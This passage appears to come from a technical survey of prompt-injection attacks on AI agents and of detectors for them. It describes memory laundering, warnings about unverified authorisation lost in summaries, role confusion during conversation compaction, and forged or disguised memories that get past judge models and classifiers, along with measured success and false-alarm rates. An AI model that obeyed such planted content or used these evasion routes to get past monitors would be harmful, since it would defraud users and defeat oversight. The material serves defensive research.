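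Xu, Xiao and colleagues count a memory as laundered if it presents outside content as the user's history, an established procedure or something like a confirmation. They tried six small open models as memory writers. On scenarios adapted from *AgentDojo*, the writers laundered between 95.8% and 100% of the memories. Attacks succeeded less often. With memories written by the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate was 49%, compared with 100% when memory kept the raw text. Condensing the text nearly always removed its source, but often also removed whatever made the attack work. Louck's second premise requires rewriting that removes the source and leaves the attack working.

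Filters that read the condensed memories gave inconsistent results. On one set of synthetic cases, a content filter cut the attack success rate from 93.3% to 20%, but it also blocked half of the legitimate actions that users had confirmed. On a second set, with more indirect wording, the rate stayed at 93.3% with the same filter. A filter for prompt injection made no difference on either set.

These results come from real models writing the summaries, and they support the claim that summaries erase sources. They may overstate how common the problem is, because the researchers had the models write memories as helpful notes, without tracking sources. The researchers also built the test to evaluate their own defence.

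### Losing the word "unverified"

Laundering can also happen without an attacker. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) examines cases where one part of an agent system passes on a claim that somebody authorised an action but drops the warning that nobody has checked the claim. Hu calls this verification-status laundering. The experiment comes close to measuring malleability directly, because real judges rule on the same action with and without the warning.

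Hu wrote 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a company dashboard. Each would be fine with proper authorisation and should not go ahead without it. Eleven language models served as judges, and each assessed the actions under four conditions. The table shows how often six of them approved:

| Judge | No claim of authorisation | Claim marked unverified | Claim with no marking | Claim marked verified |
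|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For the first four judges, removing the warning raised approval sharply, and an unmarked claim worked about as well as a verified one. Qwen2.5-14B approved 75% of these actions when nobody claimed any authorisation, so most of its rise from 9% with the warning to 98% without it came from losing the caution that the warning had produced. The last two judges approved nearly everything even with the warning. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of the actions with no claim and 99% with a claim marked unverified, so removing the warning could hardly raise its approval further.

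The unmarked version also leaves out the words attributing the claim to another agent, so the increases reflect the loss of both the attribution and the warning. Attribution was the weaker of the two when Hu tested it by itself. Qwen2.5-14B still approved 87% of the risky actions when the claim was labelled only as reported by the requester. Naming the source in a note may have little effect on a judge unless the note also marks the claim as unchecked.

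In normal use, the warning disappears far more often when a model compresses notes for memory than when it summarises a message for the next agent. Hu had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 label the outputs independently. Models that summarised messages lost the warning in 10% to 13% of 60 outputs. Models that compressed notes lost it in anywhere from 36% of notes with Mistral-7B to 90% with Llama-3.1-8B.

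Hu then put a summariser, a memory compressor and a judge in sequence. With the warning intact, the three judges tested approved between 0% and 5% of the risky actions, but also rejected between 47% and 100% of safe requests. After the text had passed through the summariser and compressor, the judges approved between 57% and 81% of the risky actions.

The warning could lose its effect even when the summary kept its wording. A more faithful summariser kept the wording in 98% of cases, but the two judges in that test still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The summaries often stated the authorisation as a fact and put the warning in a separate sentence at the end.

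Instructing the judge to accept only verified authorisation removed the effect for two Qwen models, made it larger for a smaller Qwen model, and caused Llama-3.1-8B to reject many legitimate requests. Hu also tried recording the status in a JSON field within the text to be summarised. Qwen2.5-7B preserved the field about 85% of the time and an ordinary sentence no more than 25% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B preserved the sentence every time but the field only 10% of the time.

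### When the agent compresses its conversation

A long session can cause a similar loss. When a conversation approaches the limit of what the model can read at once, the agent's software has a model summarise the earlier turns and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. Each original message has a role, which records whether it came from the user or a tool, and compaction can lose these roles.

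*Compaction Laundering* (2026) identifies one cause of laundering in coding agents. Before summarising, some agents merge all the messages into a single string and mark each message's role with an ordinary text label. They don't neutralise imitation labels inside files or web pages, so planted text can pass as something the user said. Agents that keep roles as separate data at this step don't have this weakness, because there is no text label to imitate.

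Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, in which an agent summarises its earlier context, in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI. In every case, the software inserted the summary as a user message. Any text in the summary that came from web pages or tool results therefore appears in the position that the software reserves for the user.

This undermines defences that take their permissions from the user's latest message. One of them, *Progent*, has a language model read the request and write a policy listing the tools and values that the agent may use. If a planted instruction tells the agent to pay an attacker, *Progent* normally blocks the payment because the user's request doesn't call for one. After compaction, *Progent* reads the summary in place of the request, and the summary may describe the blocked payment as unfinished work.

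To isolate the effect of position, Fei and colleagues presented the same summaries either as a user message or as a tool result. The new policy named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 runs with the user message and in none of 28 with the tool result. In a larger comparison, attacks after compaction succeeded in 31 of 100 cases with *Progent* and in 33 of 100 with no defence.

One of their tests closely resembles the supplier example. The user tells the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice, which the attacker wrote, gives a different account number as plain information. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. Policies based on the user's own words never permitted a payment to the attacker's account. Policies based on the summary permitted it in 290 of 320 cases, and in 59% when GPT-5.5 wrote the policy. In a follow-up, GPT-5.4-mini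 acted as the agent and paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

In the same study, laundering usually failed when the summariser flagged the attacker's account as suspicious. Across summaries made with the prompts that real products use, policies named the attacker's account in 65% of cases without a flag and 3% with one. When GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 summarised text containing an injected instruction, 220 summaries kept the attacker's account, and 219 of those flagged it. But the summarisers rarely flagged an account number that the attacker had presented as ordinary data. When the user first asked what a document said and later asked the agent to act on it, the policy named the attacker's account or address in 55 of 80 cases for ordinary data, compared with 9 of 79 for an injected instruction. Louck's second premise therefore holds much better for a notice like the supplier's than for an openly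 malicious order.

Compaction can also cause judge models to allow attacks. AlignmentCheck, a judge that checks whether an agent's latest action serves the user's request, flagged the attacker's transfer in 38 of 40 cases before compaction. After compaction, when the summary had replaced the request, it allowed the transfer in 42 of 180 cases where the summary kept the attacker's account and in 8 of 162 where it did not.

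How much this affects *Progent* in practice depends on how often the policy is written. Fei and colleagues wrote a new policy for each request, but *Progent*'s own software writes one per session, and a later summary can't change it. However, an agent with a fixed policy can do little beyond its first task. In sessions with two tasks and no attack, it completed the second task 7 times out of 60, compared with 41 out of 60 when the policy was renewed.

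The supplier example is harder than the rent test because the user never tells the agent which account to pay. Fei and colleagues propose giving the policy writer only the user's messages, authenticated on arrival, which solves the rent case. But when the user relies on a document to supply a value, software can't tell an honest notice from a forged one, even with a perfect record of the user's messages. Their bound still applies, and software can avoid it only by authenticating the source of the notice.

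## How classifiers and judge models look for injected instructions

Detectors do not establish whether a notice is true. They look for signs that a text is trying to control the agent, or that it has already changed what the agent is about to do. Researchers have built six main kinds:

| Detector | What it reads | What it computes | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | One item | How closely the wording resembles known attacks | A score |
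| Item judge | One item and a written question | Whether a general model considers the item malicious | A rating or verdict, often with reasons |
| Alignment judge | The user's request and the proposed action | Whether the action serves the request | A score or verdict |
| Known-answer test | One item and a test question | Whether a model still answers the test question | Pass or fail |
| Re-run | The agent's context with parts replaced | Whether the agent still proposes the same action | A match or a mismatch |
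| Panel of models | One item | Arguments for and against calling it an attack | A verdict |

### Small trained classifiers

Developers train a classifier on texts labelled as clean or as attacks, until its scores separate the two groups. When the agent receives an item, software passes the text to the classifier and blocks the item if the score exceeds a threshold. The classifier's only input is the text, and it learns to detect attacks from its training examples.

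Meta's open-source PromptGuard 2 is a well-documented example. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary processor. Both are based on DeBERTa, a family of compact language models that developers often adapt to label text. The training data combines clean text, such as web pages, user prompts and ordinary instructions, with examples of attacks. These include published injections, synthetic ones, and ones that testers wrote against earlier versions.

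Meta designed the first PromptGuard to detect any text that might redirect an agent. This produced too many false positives because the classifier had no information about what the user had asked for. Meta therefore limited PromptGuard 2 to detecting explicit techniques, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions, giving it a new role, or imitating the markers that separate parts of its input.

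On Meta's private English test set, with the threshold set to flag 1% of clean prompts, the larger version caught 97.5% of attacks and the original PromptGuard caught 21.2%. Both ranked attacks above clean prompts about equally well overall, so the improvement came at low false-positive rates, where a few high-scoring clean prompts can force the threshold up.

Other classifiers follow the same basic design. Protect AI's also uses DeBERTa and has about 185 million parameters. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) cites a score of 65.2% for it on a benchmark from the company Qualifire, compared with 97.6% for Sentinel, Qualifire's own classifier. The comparison deserves some caution because Qualifire made both the benchmark and Sentinel. Classifiers trained on known attacks may also learn to flag words such as "ignore" wherever they occur. PIGuard, originally called InjecGuard, addresses this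 problem, and its developers also made NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain such words.

### Judges that rate an item

A judge needs no special training. The developer writes a question, such as whether a text is trying to manipulate an AI agent, and a general language model answers it for each item. In one of Louck's tests, the judge scored each memory from 0 to 100 for maliciousness. A judge can detect an attack in unfamiliar wording because it interprets text more fully than a small classifier. It can also generate an explanation for its answer, although this may not be the real reason for it.

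Of the 41 defence papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, only six describe defences that can narrow an attack down to a segment of text or a single token. The others work on larger units, so after an alarm the agent may lose a whole page when only one sentence is suspect.

Developers also have to choose which model to use as the judge. A per-model judge is the same model as the agent it guards, so no second company sees the user's data, and the judge can read any language or encoding that the agent can. However, an injection that works on the agent may also work on the judge, and an update to the model could weaken both at once.

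Louck ran a per-model judge with eight models. The table gives attack success rates for blatant attacks, disguised attacks and attacks containing forged confirmations, in that order:

| Agent and judge | Attack success, no judge | Attack success, with judge | Legitimate tasks completed, without and with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 52 / 38 / 22% | 52 / 38 / 22% | 96%, 96% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54 / 29 / 29% | 0 / 10 / 10% | 96%, 92% |
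| Claude Opus 4.1 | 43 / 36 / 10% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 96%, 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 / 5 / 5% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 96%, 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68 / 40 / 33% | 0 / 10 / 29% | 92%, 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35 / 21 / 29% | 0 / 17 / 19% | 99%, 97% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 42 / 21 / 21% | 0 / 9 / 5% | 95%, 94% |
| Qwen3-235B | 48 / 32 / 30% | 1 / 16 / 19% | 97%, 97% |

Across all eight, the judge reduced attack success from 31.2% to 10.6% on average, but the results varied widely. Claude Opus 4.1's judge stopped every attack without disrupting legitimate work, while GPT-5-chat's flagged nothing. GPT-5-chat can probably recognise at least a blatant attack, so a fault in how the software put the question or read the answer is at least as plausible as a failure by the model to recognise the attacks.

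Claude Opus 4.1 carried out 43% of the blatant attacks as an agent but caught all of them as a judge, which is some evidence against the worry that agent and judge share blind spots. A model can evidently act on text that it would call malicious if asked. The Gemini 2.5 Flash result is less reassuring, since its judge only reduced the success rate of attacks with forged confirmations from 33% to 29%.

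Those attacks may exploit a weakness that Gemini has in both roles, or they may be hard for any judge. To find out, researchers would need several models to judge the same items for the same agent, but Louck paired each model only with itself. For now, a developer has more reason to choose a judge by measured performance than by whether it is the same model as the agent. An agent that runs on a very small model probably needs a larger judge. In Meta's tests of a different kind of judge, small Llama models stopped attacks but also blocked much legitimate work.

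### Judges that compare the action with the request

An alignment judge checks whether a proposed action helps with what the user asked for. It can therefore stop an action that would be harmless in another context, such as emailing a file when the user wanted only a summary.

Jia, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, apply this check throughout a conversation. Their system, Task Shield, works in four steps:

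1. A language model extracts the user's goals from the request and stores them as a list.
2. It extracts every instruction from the agent's messages and from tool outputs, including implied and nested ones.
3. It scores how much each instruction or tool call contributes to each goal, from 0 to 1, and the software adds up the scores.
4. If the total is zero, the software treats the instruction or call as misaligned. It blocks a misaligned tool call and sends the agent a warning with a reminder of the user's goals.

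The rule is lenient because even a small contribution to one goal satisfies it. The system also lets the agent correct itself instead of ending the task. On *AgentDojo*, with GPT-4o as both agent and judge, the attack success rate fell from 47.7% to 2.1%. The share of user tasks completed under attack rose from 50.1% to 69.8%, since an agent that ignores the attacker can continue the user's task.

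*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) later tested Task Shield on an expanded version of *AgentDojo*. With GPT-4o and the same type of attack, Task Shield reduced the attack success rate from 33.2% to 4.2% and raised task completion from 36.8% to 54.1%. However, it also intervened wrongly in 22.7% of tasks that contained no attack.

AlignmentCheck, the judge in Meta's LlamaFirewall, makes a similar comparison with different inputs. It reads the user's request, the agent's earlier steps, and the proposed action together with the agent's written reasoning. It does not read tool outputs directly, so planted text has less chance of influencing the judge. The check works best when the agent's reasoning reveals the attack, for example when the agent writes that it is transferring money because of instructions on a website.

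In one example from Chennabasappa and colleagues, the user asks for feedback on two coworkers' websites. The agent opens one of them, then tries to open a site the user never mentioned. AlignmentCheck flags the second visit because nothing in the request explains it. Its prompt instructs the judge to flag only actions clearly unrelated to the request, and to allow an action when in doubt.

With Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, AlignmentCheck reduced attack success from 17.6% to 2.9% in recorded *AgentDojo* runs, but it also reduced task completion from 47.7% to 43.1%. Adding PromptGuard 2 lowered attack success to 1.75% and task completion to 42.7%. The researchers scanned finished recordings, so the agents could not recover from an alarm. All the attacks used one well-known template.

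Alignment judges have more difficulty when the user delegates a decision to a document. If the request is "complete my to-do list", the agent has to follow the instructions in the list, and a judge that rejects them prevents the agent from completing the task. Wang and colleagues found that common benchmarks mostly avoid such cases by putting the whole task in the user's prompt. Defences that suppress outside instructions can therefore look better in these tests than they would in ordinary use.

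### The supplier's notice under three detectors

A classifier would probably give the fraudulent notice a low score because the notice contains no override, new role or imitation marker. The classifier has no information about who wrote the notice or what the agent will do with it.

An item judge might do better, because a general model may have learned that false changes of bank details are a common fraud. It could reasonably rate the notice as suspicious, but it would have to rate an honest notice the same way, because it lacks independent evidence about the account, such as an entry in a supplier register that nobody can edit through the agent. If the judge receives only the agent's later note, it may also have no record that the number came from a web page.

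An alignment judge would probably approve the payment because it serves the user's request. AlignmentCheck excludes the tool output that contained the account number, and the agent's reasoning may mention only "the supplier's saved bank details", so the judge's input may not show where the number came from.

Task Shield could catch the injection earlier because it also checks the web page when the agent first reads it. If the user had asked only for the supplier's opening hours, an instruction to use new bank details would not serve that goal and might trigger a warning, provided the model treated a plain announcement as an instruction. Once the user asks for a payment, however, the same details directly serve the goal.

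### Checking whether a model still follows a test instruction

Known-answer detection looks for an injection's effect on a model. The software gives the model the item being checked, along with an instruction whose correct output is known in advance, such as repeating a random code word. If the code word is missing from the output, the model may have followed a command planted in the item instead.

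In *MELON*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) object that when the test question is in the agent's own prompt, the result comes only after the agent has acted. Developers could avoid this by testing each item in a separate call to a model without tools. The supplier's notice of a new account number would pass either way, because a model can read it and still repeat the code word.

### Re-running the step with something changed

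Zhu and colleagues instead test what an action depends on. When an agent is doing its job, its next action depends on the user's request. After a successful injection, it depends mainly on the planted text, so removing the request should make little difference:

P(action | request, earlier steps, tool outputs) ≈ P(action | tool outputs)

MELON runs the agent's model twice at each step, once normally and once in a masked run. In the masked run, the software replaces the user's request with a neutral prompt that ordinarily requires no tools, leaves out the agent's earlier actions, and combines the tool outputs into one text. If both runs propose a similar tool call, the software raises an alarm. It measures similarity by converting each call into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and comparing the two lists.

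The masked run goes straight to the attacker's task, but the normal run may finish the user's task first. MELON therefore stores every call from the masked run and compares later calls in the normal run with all of them. It doesn't raise an alarm just because the masked run calls a tool, because many injections fail to influence the normal run, and stopping it then would needlessly interrupt the user's work.

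Combined with a prompt-based defence, MELON reduced attack success on *AgentDojo* to 0.32% with GPT-4o, while agents completed 68.7% of tasks. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same combination on the expanded benchmark, attack success averaged 1.2%, but agents completed only 45.1% of tasks under attack. The test versions and mixes of attacks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Both results show strong protection, but the later one suggests that the combination can leave many more of the user's tasks unfinished.

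Zhang and colleagues designed AgentSentry, which first appeared in February 2026, to keep more of that work. After a tool returns content, the software can compare four versions of the next step, without carrying out any of the actions that the re-runs propose:

| User's request | Tool output |
|---|---|
| Original | Original |
| Replaced by an audit question | Original |
| Replaced by an audit question | Cleaned |
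| Original | Cleaned |

The audit question is whether the tool output contains text meant to control the agent. If it does, the model must quote the exact passages and state the action they call for. Ordinary software then deletes those passages to produce the cleaned version.

The main comparison keeps the user's request and changes only the tool output. Let p(original) be the share of runs that propose the agent's pending action with the original output, and p(cleaned) the share that still propose it with the cleaned output. The score is

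S = p(original) − p(cleaned)

With one run of each, S is 1 if the action disappears after cleaning and 0 if it remains. The main alarm also requires that the action called for in the planted passage disappear from the audit run after cleaning. An action based on legitimate facts in the tool output should remain, because cleaning leaves those facts in place.

In one test, the user wanted to arrange a lunch, and a calendar entry contained an injected instruction to read and forward the user's email. The agent's first two actions were to look up a contact and create the event. Both remained after cleaning, so AgentSentry allowed them even though the audit had already found the injected instruction. The agent then proposed to read unread email. That action disappeared after cleaning, so AgentSentry blocked it, and the agent finished arranging the lunch.

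AgentSentry also tracks how its scores change over three consecutive tool results, and checks whether the agent is now proposing an action that an earlier audit exposed. The trend matters most when no single step looks wrong. In a set of 48 long tasks, the attacker tried to get the agent to collect too much information before sending a message to the correct recipient. Seven attacks succeeded against the full system, compared with 43 when the trend check was removed.

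With AgentSentry, none of the 949 attacks in the main *AgentDojo* tests succeeded on any of three models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max. AgentSentry intervened in 2.1% to 5.2% of attack-free tasks. Much of its advantage came from letting the agent continue with the cleaned text after an alarm. When the researchers made it stop the agent at each alarm instead, it still blocked every attack in the office-work tests, but task completion under attack fell from 92.3% to 55.4%.

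The results were weaker on a separate set of 96 longer attacks, 11 of which succeeded. Zhang and colleagues also tried 19 attacks designed around AgentSentry's mechanisms, all of which worked on an undefended agent. Two succeeded against AgentSentry, and both supplied a false recipient as ordinary data, as in the supplier example. If the audit finds no order to quote, it has nothing to delete, so the original and cleaned outputs are identical and comparing them does not block the payment.

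### Models that argue both sides

Wu and Maslowski built CourtGuard to give developers a simple detector they could run locally, without sending sensitive data to another company. One model generates an argument that an item is an injection, another generates an argument that it is harmless, and a third classifies the item using both arguments. The only input is the item's text, so the debate adds reasoning but no new evidence.

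They compared CourtGuard with a single judge on three small models. The attacks were 5,000 emails from a public prompt-injection contest, and the clean prompts were 330 examples from NotInject:

| Model | Attacks caught, single judge | Attacks caught, CourtGuard | Clean prompts flagged, single judge | Clean prompts flagged, CourtGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12b | 95.7% | 73.8% | 41.5% | 26.4% |
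| Llama-3.3-8B | 59.8% | 14.9% | 9.4% | 5.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.4% | 25.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

On average, CourtGuard's false alarm rate was 6.4 percentage points lower, and its detection rate was 19.5 points lower. With Phi-4-mini, however, it caught more attacks with no increase in false alarms, though it still missed about three quarters of attacks. The researchers tuned the prompts on Gemma and reused them for the other two models, which may have put those models at a disadvantage.

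A lower false-alarm rate is useful only if the detector has become better at telling attacks from clean text. Results on Qualifire's benchmark suggest that CourtGuard was mostly no better at this than a single judge. With Gemma, the single judge caught 98.6% of attacks and flagged 58.1% of clean prompts, while CourtGuard caught 64.7% and flagged 51.5%. Randomly ignoring about a third of the single judge's alarms would have matched CourtGuard's detection rate with only about 38% of clean prompts flagged. The paper elsewhere gives CourtGuard's detection rate in this test as 83.1%, but random discarding would still have done slightly better at that rate. By the same calculation, CourtGuard did worse than random discarding with Llama and slightly better with Phi.

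Wu and Maslowski conclude that the single judge is the better detector overall. They noticed that its answers often seemed to assume a verdict from the start, while those from CourtGuard's judge almost always covered both possibilities. Requiring a model to consider an innocent explanation may still help where false alarms are the main problem, though these tests used small models and no multi-turn attacks.

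### Use and study in 2026

Trained classifiers have the clearest record of practical use. Wu and Maslowski describe the Protect AI and Qualifire classifiers as enterprise products, and Chennabasappa and colleagues stated in April 2025 that Meta was using LlamaFirewall in production. That statement covers the whole framework and does not establish how widely Meta used AlignmentCheck, a component it still labelled experimental.

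Researchers are actively studying item judges, alignment judges and re-run methods in 2026. Louck tested per-model judges that year, and Fei and colleagues examined how AlignmentCheck behaves after an agent condenses its conversation. Zhang and colleagues compared AgentSentry with MELON, Task Shield and a DeBERTa classifier. In their test on OpenClaw, a platform for agents that run on a user's own computer, AgentSentry raised alarms in 113 of 120 attacked workflows and 2 of 60 clean ones. They list known-answer detection among existing defences but left it out of their main comparison.

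## What a judge misses and what it blocks by mistake

A judge has far more chances to block legitimate work by mistake than to miss an attack, because most of what an agent reads and does is harmless.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 items contains an injection, and that a judge catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean items. Among 100,000 items, the judge catches 95 of the 100 injections and flags 999 of the 99,900 clean items. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged items, or about 9%, contain an injection.

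In general,

share of alarms that are real = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the share of items that contain an injection, r is the share of injections that the judge catches, and f is its false positive rate. Raising r to 100% would hardly change the result, because it would add only five real alarms. Cutting f to 0.1% would make about half of the alarms real. The value of 1 in 1,000 for p is an assumption. An agent that answers email from strangers will probably meet more injections than one that edits a company's own files.

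False alarms also add up over a long task. With a 1% false positive rate and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from about 18% over 20 clean items to about 39% over 50. However, a false alarm may cause only a short delay if the agent can try another way of doing the same thing.

### Louck's judges against three styles of attack

In Louck's test of per-model judges, the benefit depended heavily on how the attacker worded the planted memory. The table pools results for all eight models, but its last column leaves out GPT-5-chat, whose judge flagged nothing. That column is approximate because it comes from rounded figures for each model.

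| Style of planted memory | Attack success, no judge | Attack success, with judge | Relative reduction | Relative reduction without GPT-5-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 43.8% | 6.5% | 85% | Over 99% |
| Disguised | 27.6% | 12.2% | 56% | 66% |
| Forged approval | 22.2% | 12.9% | 42% | 48% |

GPT-5-chat accounted for nearly all the blatant attacks that got past a judge, and so for most of the 6.5%. The other seven judges caught almost every blatant attack. Results were weaker on the other two styles, and the same decline appears when GPT-5-chat is left out.

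The forged approvals are Louck's "whitebox" attacks, which were designed against Louck's own origin-based defence. Nobody revised them in response to the judge's answers, so the 12.9% success rate doesn't measure how often an attack tailored to the judge would succeed.

Blatant attacks worked best on undefended agents, but disguised attacks and forged approvals worked better when a judge was in place. An attacker who used the most successful style against each model would have succeeded about 44% of the time without a judge and 17% with one. The 17% figure is a fairer measure of the remaining risk than the overall average of 10.6%, which assumes that attackers use all three styles equally often.

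On average, the judges reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 95.9% to 93.0%. About two thirds of that loss came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose completion rate fell from 96% to 81%. Its judge let no attacks through, and neither did Claude Opus 4.1's.

A judge could help less with Sonnet, which carried out no more than 10% of attacks of any style when undefended. If one task in 1,000 contained a blatant attack, then over 10,000 tasks the judge would prevent about one successful attack and block about 1,500 legitimate tasks. That might be worthwhile if the attack could empty a bank account, but it would hardly be worthwhile for an agent that sorts email.

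The zero for Sonnet is also weak evidence that its judge catches everything. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ajar* that an attack success rate depends on the agent as well as the defence. If the agent would have ignored a planted memory anyway, the judge can miss it without raising that rate.

### Four published attacks on memory

Louck also rebuilt four memory attacks that other researchers had published, and ran them on the same eight models:

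| Attack | What it puts in memory | Attack success, no judge | Attack success, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemMorph | Records disguised as technical facts, which lead the agent to choose the wrong tool | 27% | 1% |
| MemoryGraft | False records of past successes, which return when a similar task comes up | 41% | 3% |
| Trojan Hippo | A dormant instruction to send data out | 78% | 44% |
| Conversational Trojan | A hidden trigger, planted through ordinary dialogue | 7% | 0% |
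| All four | | 38.2% | 12.0% |

The judges nearly eliminated three of the attacks, and Trojan Hippo accounts for more than nine tenths of the remaining successes. It still succeeded 44% of the time on average across the eight models. GPT-5-chat's judge cannot be the main reason, because one model could contribute at most 12.5 of those 44 percentage points, even if every Trojan Hippo attack on it succeeded. The attack must have succeeded at least 36% of the time on average on the other seven models.

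Louck doesn't explain why the judges did so badly here. One possible reason is that an instruction to send certain information to a certain address resembles a preference a user might well save, such as copying a colleague into project emails. Whether the instruction is harmful depends on who owns the address, just as whether the supplier's notice is harmful depends on who owns the bank account. If so, the overall figure of 12.0% is falsely reassuring, because an attacker who wanted data would choose the attack that works.

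### Moving the threshold

A poor result might simply mean that the developer set the threshold badly. To test this, Louck varied the threshold for the judge that rated memories from 0 to 100. The test used three models, 81 episodes with laundered attacks and 27 legitimate episodes:

| Blocking threshold | Successful laundered attacks, out of 81 | Legitimate actions allowed, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
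| 0 | None | None |
| 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 23 |
| 50 | 18 | 24 |
| 75 | 21 | All 27 |
| 100 | 45 | All 27 |

The only setting that blocked every attack also blocked every legitimate action. Louck concludes that no threshold separates laundered memories from legitimate ones because both look benign, and that the problem is structural rather than one of calibration.

That conclusion is right if "separates" means separating them perfectly, but the judge could partly tell attacks from legitimate actions. Lowering the threshold from 100 to 75 reduced the attack success rate from 55.6% to 25.9% without blocking any of the 27 legitimate actions. If the judge couldn't tell the two groups apart, a change that stopped about half of the previously successful attacks should also have stopped about half of the legitimate actions.

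Louck's explanation fits the remaining 21 attacks much better. Lowering the threshold from 75 to 20 stopped only six more of them and blocked four legitimate actions. Lowering it again to 5 stopped another 12 attacks but blocked 14 more legitimate actions, over half of the total. No useful threshold could guarantee that every attack would be stopped, but a developer who would otherwise have no defence would have good reason to use 75.

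The sample is too small to show that this setting causes no false alarms. It blocked none of the 27 legitimate episodes, but the true false-alarm rate could still be about 10%, and by the earlier arithmetic even a 1% rate can mean that most alarms are false. Louck also tested every threshold on the same episodes, so 75 is the best choice for those episodes but may not be for new ones. The number of successful attacks is a multiple of three at every setting, which suggests that Louck ran a smaller set of scenarios three times each.

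### False alarms on harmless tool outputs

Measuring false alarms properly requires a large number of ordinary items that are certain to be clean. *Passing the Test You Trained On* obtains them by running the correct tool calls for each task in *AgentDojo* and in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for a shop and an airline. No attacker and no language model takes part, so every output is harmless. The study tested 15 classifiers and two judges. The table shows six of these detectors, counting a task as stopped if the detector flagged any of its clean outputs:

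| Detector | Clean tasks stopped, *AgentDojo* | Clean tasks stopped, τ-bench | Injections caught at 1% false positives, *AgentDojo* | Injections caught at 1% false positives, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 69.1% | 80.3% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 20.9% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| PromptGuard 2, larger version | 2.1% | 0% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 1.6% | 82.2% | 100% |
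| Judge using Qwen2.5-7B | Not given | 9.0% | 57.4% | 54.3% |
| Judge using Llama-3.1-8B | Not given | 9.6% | 55.3% | 78.3% |

The first two columns use each detector's default threshold. PIGuard mistakenly gave the highest possible score to a message confirming that a password had changed. The Protect AI classifier flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of *AgentDojo*'s clean tool outputs.

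Part of the cause is the format of tool outputs, which often consist of field names followed by values. The classifiers that did worst had no training on text like this. When the researcher removed the field names, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% in one test, and it caught about as many injections as before. This change is easy to make, but with the threshold set for 1% false positives, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of injections.

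These results also suggest that false alarms cluster in certain tasks instead of occurring independently. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of *AgentDojo*'s clean outputs, and the tasks averaged 3.5 outputs each. Independent errors would have stopped about 70% of tasks, but PIGuard stopped 60%. Variation in task length also contributes to this difference. With clustering, users whose work produces outputs that PIGuard tends to flag would meet false alarms constantly, while others might never see one.

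The two judges read the user's request along with the tool output, but still did worse than the best classifiers. On *AgentDojo*, the Qwen judge at its default setting caught 77.5% of injections and flagged 6.7% of clean outputs. With false positives reduced to 1%, it caught only 57.4% of injections. Both judges use small models from about two years ago, so newer ones may well do better.

What a judge catches also depends on the question in its prompt. In this study, the question was whether the text tried to make the agent do something the user had not requested. On BIPIA, a collection of injections in emails, tables and code, the Qwen judge caught between 61% and 69% of attacks involving code. It caught only 1% of the attacks that changed how the agent answered the user's own question, for example by making it write the answer backwards. With a broader question, the judge might catch more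 of these attacks but would probably also raise more false alarms. The researcher did not test one.

### False alarms on harmless actions

Detectors that check proposed actions can fail for a similar reason. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that passes actions through several checks, including a DeBERTa classifier and a language-model judge. When the classifier checked every kind of action, the system blocked 18 of 50 legitimate ones, 14 of them because of the classifier. It labelled ordinary file changes, emails and web requests as injections with complete confidence, because it had been trained on the wording of injections rather than the contents of agents' actions.

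The default version of the system sends those kinds of actions to the judge instead, and it blocked none of the 50. That result was partly luck. The judge had caused the other four errors, all on commands that the change did not affect. *Parallax* reports that those commands took the same route both times, but the judge returned different answers.

Sharma and colleagues found similar instability when they tested five defences, including *Progent* and Claude Code's auto mode, on tool calls that a task needed and calls that it didn't. The amount of unnecessary access that a defence allowed changed with the model making the decisions, and also when the researchers repeated the same questions. One defence appeared strict partly because it refused calls that agents were entitled to make. Two others allowed almost the same amount of unnecessary access, but the agents' task completion rate was 37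 percentage points higher with one than with the other. A developer therefore can't assume that a defence's false positive rate will stay the same when the model changes.

*AgentTrust* (2026) combines a judge with fixed rules. It applies the rules first and uses the judge's verdict only when its confidence is high. On 630 actions, adding the judge cut the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.1% to 0.9%, while the false positive rate stayed at 2.1%. The system's mistakes on legitimate actions were warnings at worst, never blocks. Even so, at a 2.1% false positive rate, an agent that took 50 legitimate actions would have about a 65% chance of at least one warning if the errors were independent.

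### Claude Code's two-stage judge

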